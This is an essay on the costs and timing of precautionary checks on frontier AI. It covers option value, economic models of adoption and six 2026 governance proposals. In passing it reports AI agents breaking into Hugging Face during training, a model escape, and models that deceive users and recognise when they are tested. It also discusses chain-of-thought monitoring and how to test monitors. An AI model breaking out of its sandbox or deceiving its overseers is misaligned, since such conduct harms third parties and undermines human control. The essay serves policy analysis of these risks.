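A regulator can also combine checks. If their errors are independent, the checks during training and before release are together worth 4.95. The later check catches most of the unacceptable models that the earlier one missed, but acceptable models have two chances of being wrongly flagged. The pair is worth only 0.45 more than the check before release alone, so adding the check during training isn't worthwhile if running it costs more than that. If the earlier check catches only models that the later one would have caught anyway, the gain shrinks to 0.09. Adding the check before training as a third would cut the total to 2.6, but with H at 1,000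 it would raise the total from 73.0 to 77.2.

The formula assumes that a false alarm destroys the whole benefit of an acceptable model. If it only causes a delay, with a loss of 5, the check before training is worth 2.1 instead of −0.6. A weak early test is therefore much easier to defend if failing it leads to stricter conditions or a second look rather than a ban. The formula also leaves out the money saved by stopping early, which can decide whether a developer finishes a doubtful project.

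### The value of keeping a choice open

Waiting can be valuable when one choice is irreversible and better information is coming. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed this for the development of wild land. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

Suppose that developing a valley would earn 4 in the first decade and 8 afterwards. If it is left wild, the valley is worth nothing in the first decade and then either 20 or nothing, with equal probability. If people must choose now between developing it and preserving it for good, development is better, because it earns 12 while preservation is worth 10 on average. But if they will know the valley's value after ten years, they can wait, then keep it wild if it is worth 20 and develop it for 8 if it isn't. Waiting is worth 0.5 ×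 20 + 0.5 × 8 = 14, more than either alternative.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that builds a factory gives up the chance to wait and see how the market develops, so a small expected profit does not justify building.

The two traditions measure option value differently, as Traeger (2014) explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. Arrow and Fisher's "quasi-option value" is the value of learning if people preserve the land for now, which in the example is 4 (14 minus 10). Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net gain from waiting, which is 2 (14 minus 12). A regulator deciding whether to delay a model needs Dixit and Pindyck's figure, because it subtracts what society gives up by waiting.

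### Harm and delay can both be irreversible

The valley example has only one irreversible choice, but the costs of caution can be irreversible too. The OECD makes this point about investment in equipment that has only one use. Charles Kolstad studied the case of pollution control, where a society that buys the equipment and then learns that the pollution is mild can't quickly get its money back. This is a reason to wait before buying.

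For a frontier model, the irreversible harms include stolen weights and attacks on other people's computers. Delay can also cause irreversible losses, such as medical discoveries that come too late for some patients or a lead that a developer never regains. A delay of a few weeks usually loses a few weeks of benefits, whereas nobody can recall stolen weights, so preventing irreversible harm seems to matter more when the delay is short. This is less clear for a halt with no end date.

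*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, considers running a pilot as an alternative to committing or waiting. A company can use a pilot to learn about its own needs at a limited cost while keeping the larger decision open. Waiting costs less, but the company learns nothing specific to itself. The study also cites Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal's warning that a series of decisions isn't automatically a real option. The decision-maker needs a credible right to choose later, a limit on what it can lose and a real decision to make when the time comes.

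Limited internal use of a new model resembles a pilot, but it doesn't always meet those conditions. The Hugging Face breach showed that testing can harm outsiders, so the possible loss is not limited to what the developer spends. The right to stop later also has little value if nobody can exercise it. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should start building that ability now, through reporting rules, whistleblower protection and the capacity to test models, because it takes a long time to develop. They expect these measures to impose only negligible burdens on companies. That is plausible for reporting rules but less so for mandatory tests, which could delay a release.

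### Does the prospect of learning justify more caution now?

The prospect that science will soon reveal more about a danger justifies more caution in the meantime only under certain conditions, according to Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000). *Scientific progress and irreversibility* models a society that consumes a product that may be toxic. The damage grows with the total amount consumed over two periods, and research between the periods gives some information about how toxic the product is. The paper examines whether better research should make people consume less in the first period.

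Better research has two opposing effects on how cautious people should be now. It lets them adjust their later consumption to the facts, so they can expect to be better off in future and have less reason for caution today. But it also makes their later consumption more variable, with much more after good news and much less after bad news. That is a reason to hold back now, as a family might save more when its income becomes less certain.

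In the standard case, the second effect is stronger only if relative risk aversion is below one, meaning that an extra unit of consumption would still be worth more than half as much to people after their consumption doubled. More generally, prudence, the tendency to save against an uncertain future, must be more than twice as strong as the dislike of risk. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of relative risk aversion from 0.1 to 100, so nobody can say with confidence that the condition holds.

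In one of their numerical examples, where relative risk aversion is 0.5, the prospect of better research cuts the best level of early consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 if society can't later remove the toxic product. When relative risk aversion is 2 and removal is possible, the same prospect raises early consumption.

This result is most relevant to harms that build up as people use AI more, such as a gradual loss of skills. Releasing a model's weights is closer to the decision about Arrow and Fisher's valley, because it is a single step that nobody can reverse. Their argument for waiting holds even for someone indifferent to risk.

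### Economic models of AI

Economists have applied these ideas to AI directly, and their advice depends mainly on how they think people learn about its dangers.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which some industries can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that one is unlikely, so it should adopt the technology first in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage, and in others as its confidence grows.

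In their illustration, the technology has a 20% chance of being the disastrous kind, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. Under the best policy, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. The best policy is slower for the faster-growing technology because the possible damage grows with the technology's power, and because a short delay takes away little of a very large future benefit.

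Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax can slow them down. If the most harmful uses would still spread first under a tax, a government can bar the riskiest industries from using the technology until a set date and let the others proceed.

Their model is a poor guide to delays of a few months. It assumes that people learn as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. With their numbers, one year without a disaster lowers the 20% probability only to about 19.2%. People would learn almost nothing from a six-week delay unless someone used the time to test the AI model.

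*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that how fast to adopt a technology depends on how society learns about its harms. It compares "lab learning", in which researchers can discover harms without releasing the technology, with learning by doing, in which wider use makes discovery more likely. If harms appear only in use and society can withdraw the technology, fast adoption may be right even when the technology looks slightly harmful on average.

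An example with invented numbers and no discounting shows why. In each of two periods, full adoption brings a benefit of 1, and there is a 26% chance that it also does damage of 4. Full adoption therefore loses an average of 0.04 per period.

| Choice in the first period | Average result over both periods |
|---|---|
| No adoption in either period | 0 |
| Full adoption, reversible | +0.70 |
| Full adoption, irreversible | −0.08 |
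| Half adoption, irreversible | about +0.14 |

If adoption is reversible, society accepts a small expected loss, learns whether the technology is harmful, and keeps it only if it isn't. If adoption is irreversible, full adoption is a mistake, but adopting at half scale is still better than not adopting. Half-scale adoption gives society an even chance of discovering the harm, and if society does discover it, only half the damage continues.

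Gans thinks learning in the lab works best when the lab resembles the real world. It may fail when people change their behavior in response to the technology, as students might with AI tutors. This suggests that different dangers need different checks. Testers can find out before release whether a model can break into a computer, but not how it will affect schools.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine learning by doing and learning by waiting in one model. In the model, a regulator oversees a company that may know more than the regulator does and gains more from risk than society does. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale up the technology in each period. The regulator adjusts the cap as evidence arrives, setting it at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself.

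The cap works even though the regulator doesn't know what the company knows. If a company that likes risk goes slower than the cap allows, it must have a good reason, and a more cautious society would also want it to slow down. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the cap gives the best guaranteed result across everything the company might know and all the preferences they consider. It is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never later have reason to abandon, which matters because developers have already weakened their own commitments. A series of precautionary checks approximates such a cap if each check limits how far the next stage can go.

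In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks what a developer should do with the time it gains by waiting. He considers a government that wants to limit the monthly risk of humans permanently losing control of AI without delaying development by more than a year, so that a rival can't catch up. He takes his numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe.

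To stay under the risk limit, safety research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. With every chip assigned to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the research takes about 17 months in total. The government can allow 30 months, the original 18 plus the year's delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario implies, no policy can satisfy both limits.

Under one policy that can succeed, the developer spends the first year entirely on safety research and then repeats the original development path. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so the same path uses an eighth of its chips instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. The policy succeeds if safety research is at least 69% as productive as the scenario implies. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have got from AI services over five years.

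Gan's scenario favours an early delay because three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of development, so waiting at the start adds little risk. But an early delay works only if safety research on weaker models still protects people from stronger ones. If its lessons go out of date, some of the waiting should come later. Gan stresses that his numbers are not estimates. In surveys of AI researchers, the median estimates of the risk are 5% to 10%, far below 75%.

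### Objections

A regulator can't observe the probability p, and reasonable people disagree about it by a factor of ten or more. One response is to calculate how high p must be for a check to be worthwhile. With the numbers in the earlier table, the threshold is about 12% for a check before training, 3.6% for one during training and 1.8% for one before release. The choice between the last two doesn't depend on p, because they prevent the same share of the harm and the later one raises fewer false alarms. Uncertainty about p therefore matters more for deciding whether to check than for deciding when. The regulator still needs to know d and c, which it can at least partly measure through testing and records of past incidents.

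People may also reasonably dislike unknown probabilities more than known ones. In *Precautionary principle*, Gollier and Treich list this ambiguity aversion as one of three effects that could support precaution, along with irreversibility and saving against an uncertain future. They also warn that interested parties can exploit a lack of evidence, for example to justify protectionism.

**The harm may have no limit.** If H includes human extinction and extinction is treated as infinitely bad, any check with the slightest chance of preventing it is justified, whatever its drawbacks, and the formula can't be used to choose between checks. The benefits can be enormous too. Charles Jones studied an economy in which AI speeds up growth but has a small chance of causing extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman report that his answer depends on how averse people are to risk and on whether the benefit of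 extra consumption has an upper limit. A more practical approach is to try several large but finite values of H. As H grows, false alarms matter less, and the best single check becomes the one with the largest d × c, which in the invented example still isn't the check before training.

If a competitor would soon build an equally harmful model, stopping one developer prevents less harm. If half the harm would happen anyway, the value of the check before release falls from 4.5 to 1.8, and the value of the one during training falls from 3.6 to 0.9. But the rival may also supply some of the lost benefit. If it supplies half of that too, every value in the table halves, and the checks that were worthwhile before still are. Society can therefore gain from a check even when it makes the developer lose customers, which helps explain why few companies would adopt one voluntarily. Gollier and Treich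 (2003), in *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, reach a similar conclusion about competitive economies in general.

Competing governments face the same problem, though racing isn't inevitable. In a model of two countries, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that a mutual pause on superintelligence is more likely to last if the winner's advantage is smaller. Moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also helps, because neither side can be sure that racing would succeed. If so, convincing demonstrations that superintelligence is near could make a pause harder to sustain, even though they would also make the danger clearer.

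**Some things can be learned only by going ahead.** Waiting has no option value if nothing new will be known afterward. If nobody were going to learn the valley's value, waiting would be worth 10, less than developing it at once. Gans recommends small experiments over a pause for this reason in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Project Syndicate). Writing in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face breach, Koh and Sanguanmoo also thought the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause looked premature. Their reason was that people had learned a great deal from continued scaling and it had not caused significant harm.

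The objection is strong against a halt during which nobody studies anything. It is weaker against a check that lets the developer take a small step, such as a short training run or use by a few employees, and requires the results of that step before a larger one. As with gradual release, this works only if the small step can reveal the danger.

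## How do the main proposals place the checks, and which does the tradeoff favour?

Four of the six proposals below appeared between November 18 and 30, 2026, while the leading developers were arguing in public about how to slow down. Of the other two, both from 2025, one would leave development almost unrestricted and the other would stop frontier work everywhere. The six differ in what evidence is available at the check, who decides, what would be lost by stopping, and what harm could already have happened by then.

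### Regulating use instead of development

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to unfold over decades. They want governments to regulate what people do with AI and to make society more resilient, so that it can absorb and repair harm from any source. Their measures include reporting adverse events, protecting whistleblowers and encouraging defenders, such as software companies, to use AI themselves.

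Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" that misuse often depends on context that a model lacks. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the sender is advertising a product or trying to steal a password, but a filter on the recipient's inbox has more information. They also warn that keeping powerful AI in a few hands creates single points of failure. Under their approach, officials would have the best evidence, because it comes from real use, and their refusal would stop one product or practice.

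In 2026, however, some harm came before there was any use to regulate, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that better defences would have kept the agents out, and that the same defences work against developers who ignore the rules. This is a good answer for break-ins, since the victims can usually repair their systems, but a poor one for an engineered pandemic, which could kill many people while society was still adapting. Their expectation of slow change is also about how quickly businesses adopt AI, and a model can attack a server while it is still in training, before it has any customers.

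### A developer's own review

OpenAI's policy statement of November 18 would place the checks inside the company, with one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. The company's leaders decide whether the model proceeds, with advice from senior staff and oversight by a board committee.

The company has the information first, which is the best reason to let it decide. OpenAI's staff can see an alert within minutes, whereas the Australian government learned of the Medicare breach after 12 weeks. OpenAI can also change its systems as soon as it learns something. IT之家 reports that OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face breach that sandboxes alone could not contain capable models, and that it therefore rebuilt its research systems and stopped connecting frontier training environments to the live internet.

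A review between stages doesn't address harm that occurs during a stage, and both the July breach and the September escape happened during research. OpenAI's September guidelines would partly close this gap by requiring safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so for now its reviewers have to rely on weaker evidence.

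The obvious objection is that the company judges itself. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and that the company put growth before safety. In response, OpenAI can point to its 11-day halt and the outside assessors it has let in.

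OpenAI itself has given a better reason not to rely on self-review. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and says the September halt had a "real competitive cost". Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google, one of those rivals, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Even honest reviewers at OpenAI will therefore always have a commercial reason to approve what they review.

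### Common limits on log-perplexity

On November 22, Jakub Pachocki, writing for OpenAI, proposed that all frontier developers agree not to go beyond a certain log-perplexity, combined with other measurements, until people's ability to understand and monitor models had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having a second system read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Developers would then agree on another limit.

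Pachocki doesn't say what the first limit should be. OpenAI has reached about 0.76, and he expects further major abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, so a useful limit would presumably lie between those values.

This puts the check where developers' forecasts are most accurate. They can predict the loss before a run, watch it fall during the run and stop at the limit. Apart from theft of the weights, hardly any harm could have happened by then. Developers who stopped would give up a better base model but could still improve and sell their existing ones.

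A limit on loss also doesn't weaken as training becomes more efficient, unlike a FLOP limit. Pachocki considers this important because AI is starting to contribute to research on pre-training. He thinks an "avalanche" of improvements is conceivable as soon as 2027, and doubts that alignment and monitoring would improve fast enough for developers to use them all.

The main difficulty is that OpenAI's own models gained a great deal of ability between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while their loss barely changed, so a limit on loss would have missed most of that gain. Pachocki's "other measurements" are meant to cover such gains, but he doesn't specify them. A developer could also stay within the limit by training less on the kind of code used in the test, while its model improved at biology or persuasion. An independent body could make this harder by keeping several secret test sets and changing them often.

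The milestone needs as much work as the limit, because without an agreed test, the companies that want to go past the limit would decide whether they may. One workable test would be to hide known misbehavior in a large set of recorded sessions and require a new monitor to find an agreed share of it.

Pachocki doesn't say who would enforce the limits. Competitors who agree to restrict their products may also break antitrust law. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* mentions Amodei's suggestion that governments grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. So even a voluntary agreement would probably need some government help.

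### Amodei's legislation and the waiting period

In his essay of November 30, Amodei proposes giving the main decisions to the US government. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) summarises the proposed law. Developers would assess the risks before each new training run, internal use of a model and release. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test the model for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and the regulator could ban a release. The law could also forbid training or deploying models above capability thresholds set by an agency unless they had matching safeguards.

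The newest element is a waiting period. For 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model, a developer could not use it to improve later models, and the agency could extend the wait. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successor without human involvement. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait for its own models, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this could grow over time.

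A 60-day wait delays progress by much less than 60 days, because researchers continue with the previous model. Suppose the new model would make research 20% faster. In 60 days with the old one, the researchers do 60 days' work instead of 72. Once they get the new model, they make up the missing 12 days' work in 10 days, so the wait has delayed them by 10 days. If the new model would double their speed, the delay is 30 days. The rule therefore has little effect on small improvements and more on large jumps, which is when people most need time to catch up.

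Using the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait after each new model would delay superintelligence by a total of 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. In September Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two", but on these estimates his waiting period would gain much less.

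Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's 14 days absurdly short. He supposes that rapid self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude to reach a decisive level of capability. Six 14-day waits would then delay that point by at most 84 days. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he should stop.

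Amodei's waiting period is easier to defend for what people could learn during it than for how much it would slow progress. The trial of AI help for laboratory novices needed eight weeks in the lab, and METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks. A 90-day wait would have been long enough for either, if the preparations were complete and the analysis was quick, but 14 days would have been too short for both. A longer wait could therefore produce evidence that developers now get only after the next model exists.

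The wait would do this only if evaluators had access from the first day. A wait that ends automatically is also not a precautionary check, because the developer may continue regardless of what the evaluators find. The agency's power to extend the wait could make it one if the law specified what the developer had to show before continuing.

Drafting such a law would be difficult. A developer could divide one large improvement into several small ones, so that no model was "significantly" more capable than the last. Another company could buy access to the new model and use it for the same research, unless the law covered customers too. Safety work would be exempt, although safety and capability research require overlapping skills.

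Writing in thezvi, Mowshowitz worries more that the rest of the law would be too weak. He values the risk reports that companies already publish, but doubts that anyone could write requirements for them that a reluctant company couldn't game. Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps a separate policy that it actually follows. Independent audits would help only if somebody had to act on them. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that existing liability should remain but can't ensure safety alone.

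The legislation also leaves a gap in the middle of development. A risk assessment before training would rely on forecasts and experience with earlier models. An assessment before internal use would have much better evidence but would come after most of the RL. The regulator could use its power to block training during this period. OpenAI's requirement of documentation before an RL run continues targets this gap more directly.

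### A ceiling on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the company's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for a limit on how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may exceed people. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards are sufficient, starting with evidence that people can still monitor the model.

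Altman and Brockman worry about a danger that most checks would miss. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes their view that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. For example, a government might follow an AI's economic advice for ten years because nobody can find a mistake in it. There would be no incident to investigate and a safety test would find nothing wrong, but by the end officials would have no independent basis for refusing the advice.

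Nobody has a scale for measuring how much smarter than people a model is. OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other evaluations, and calls it its closest approximation to a model's IQ. But in 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at guessing the next token than even a small version of GPT-3. By that measure, AI overtook people before ChatGPT existed. Perplexity can help rank models, but it can't show how far a model exceeds human understanding.

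Altman calls the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, which is reasonable for a first statement. The proposal leaves out who would decide, and UA.News points out that OpenAI also doesn't explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Stopping at the ceiling could one day mean giving up enormous benefits. For now, a developer can easily support the idea because it gives up nothing by doing so, as nobody claims to have built a system that would reach the ceiling. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future. Meanwhile, models far below any such ceiling could do a great deal of harm, as the breaches of 2026 suggest.

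### An international halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to cause human extinction. Its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), recommends that governments first build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to restrict dangerous AI work worldwide, and then use it to halt frontier development.

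The argument for a halt is that developers can't predict what the next model will be able to do, don't know how to control one much smarter than themselves, and might not survive the first serious failure. This argument is general, so a halt doesn't require evidence about any particular model. If all of it is true, a halt is the more corrigible choice, because governments can reverse it, unlike extinction. A halt that binds everyone also removes the fear of losing to a rival. The off switch is useful even to people who don't want a halt now, because it keeps the option open in case they want one later.

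Amodei opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states could then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz replies that this objection applies only if the United States stops alone, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If Amodei would not, his case depends on his other two reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei asserts that belief without explaining it.

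A treaty limiting training compute would be hard to enforce, and would become harder to enforce over time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's researchers drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. At the utilization assumed earlier, a 90-day run at the 10^24 FLOP limit needs about 320 H100s. If training became 3× as efficient each year, the same result would take about 36 H100s after two years, which is still above the monitoring threshold. At 6× a year, it would take about nine, which is below it. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes it harder to enforce, but inspectors would find such research much harder to detect than a data center.

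The United States and China have so far agreed to much less. In a note to his essay, Amodei welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline would be useful, but it is a much smaller step than letting each other's inspectors into data centers. US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed to permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Such a law would not by itself bind anyone abroad.

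A halt would also sacrifice the most, because it would delay whatever more capable models could do for medicine and science by an unknown length of time. It might be hard to know when to end the halt if some dangers appear only in models that nobody is allowed to build. MIRI can answer that researchers still have plenty to learn from existing models, which already deceive their users and recognise when they are being tested.

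### Self-interest and regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's leading companies shape its rules to protect themselves. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in 2025, saying it used fear to win rules that suited it. UA.News reports that critics gained new material in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. One of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws.

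The charge fits the risk assessments and audits in Amodei's plan better than some other parts, because they have large fixed costs. If they cost $20 million per model, they would add 4% to the cost of a $500 million model and 40% to that of a $50 million model. Exempting small models would protect most startups, but a company trying to reach the frontier would still face a higher barrier than Anthropic did.

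The waiting period, by contrast, would most restrict the company with the most capable model, while a follower that was only catching up could use its new model at once. Amodei also says that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that obeying a regulator should not protect a company from lawsuits, both of which a company seeking only its own protection would oppose.

The economist Alex Tabarrok offers a different defence, arguing, in UA.News' account, that real capture happens over years and mostly in private, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and are wary of the industry. This is reassuring about how Congress would write the law, but less so about the years afterwards, when a specialised agency would keep revising technical thresholds and depend on the developers for much of its expertise.

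Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video startup Argil, objects that the regulator would be a single point of failure. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off. A law could reduce this danger, though not remove it, by making officials publish their reasons and letting developers appeal to a court. But if no regulator has the power to switch AI off, the companies keep it, and they have a more direct interest in the outcome. OpenAI's proposals are more open to the charge of self-interest than Amodei's because, in their present form, they would let the companies both write the rules and judge whether they had kept them.

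A company's motives are a reason to look closely at who sets the thresholds and who can change them, but they don't show whether a check would work. Even if Anthropic's warnings are a familiar sales pitch, as Tech Trenches says, an outside body could still decide when the company's delay should end.

### What each proposal assumes

| Proposal | Evidence at the check | Who decides | What stopping costs | Harm that could already have happened |
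|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate use (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Records of real use | Existing regulators and courts | One product or practice | Everything during training and internal use, and early harm after release |
| Developer's own review (OpenAI) | Tests, monitoring and partial safety cases | The company's leaders, with a board committee | Delay and lost ground, though the base model survives | Incidents within the current stage |
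| Common limits on loss (Pachocki) | Forecast and measured loss, and progress in monitoring | The developers jointly | A better base model for each of them | Theft of the weights, and harm from models within the limit |
| Legislation (Amodei) | Forecasts before training, and tests of the finished model later | A federal agency | Weeks or months per model, longer if the agency refuses | Incidents during RL, unless the agency intervenes there |
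| Ceiling on superintelligence (Altman and Brockman) | Loss and other tests, with no agreed comparison to people | Not specified | The benefits of superintelligence while the limit holds | Harm from any model below the ceiling |
| International halt (MIRI) | A general argument about future models | A coalition of governments | The benefits of all more capable models | Harm from existing models |

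The tradeoff favours regulating use if most harms appear after release and people can notice and repair them. Poor forecasts strengthen this case, because an early check would then stop many harmless models. The tradeoff favours OpenAI's internal review if harm begins during training but stays moderate, so that a quick response matters more than an independent one.

Preferring Pachocki's limits requires expecting greater harm and trusting one particular forecast. The loss would have to indicate when dangerous abilities are likely to arrive, even if nobody can say which ones, and later training would have to add little to what the base model already contained. Amodei's legislation depends less on forecasts. It makes sense if the possible harm is very large, if much of it could begin with internal use or AI research, and if testers can learn a lot about a finished model within about three months.

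The ceiling addresses a harm that would remain after developers had solved the ordinary problems of misuse and misbehavior. Prioritizing it makes sense only for someone who thinks that people will reach that point safely and will then be able to measure what the ceiling limits. The halt rests on the most pessimistic set of assumptions: a single failure could be final, neither forecasts nor tests would give adequate warning, and the failure could come before anyone had decided to release the model. It also requires some optimism that governments would comply, since a halt that one powerful state evades could be worse than none.

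The evidence from 2026 supports two of these assumptions, that forecasts of specific abilities are poor and that harm can begin before release, but does not settle how severe the worst harm could be. The tradeoff therefore favours Amodei's legislation over the other five proposals, provided that the regulator also checks RL runs before they continue and can extend the waiting period when the evidence is inadequate. Regulating use and building resilience would still be worthwhile, because no check will stop every dangerous model. Anyone convinced that one failure could be final has good reason to want the halt, and even someone unsure has reason to want governments to be able to enforce one.
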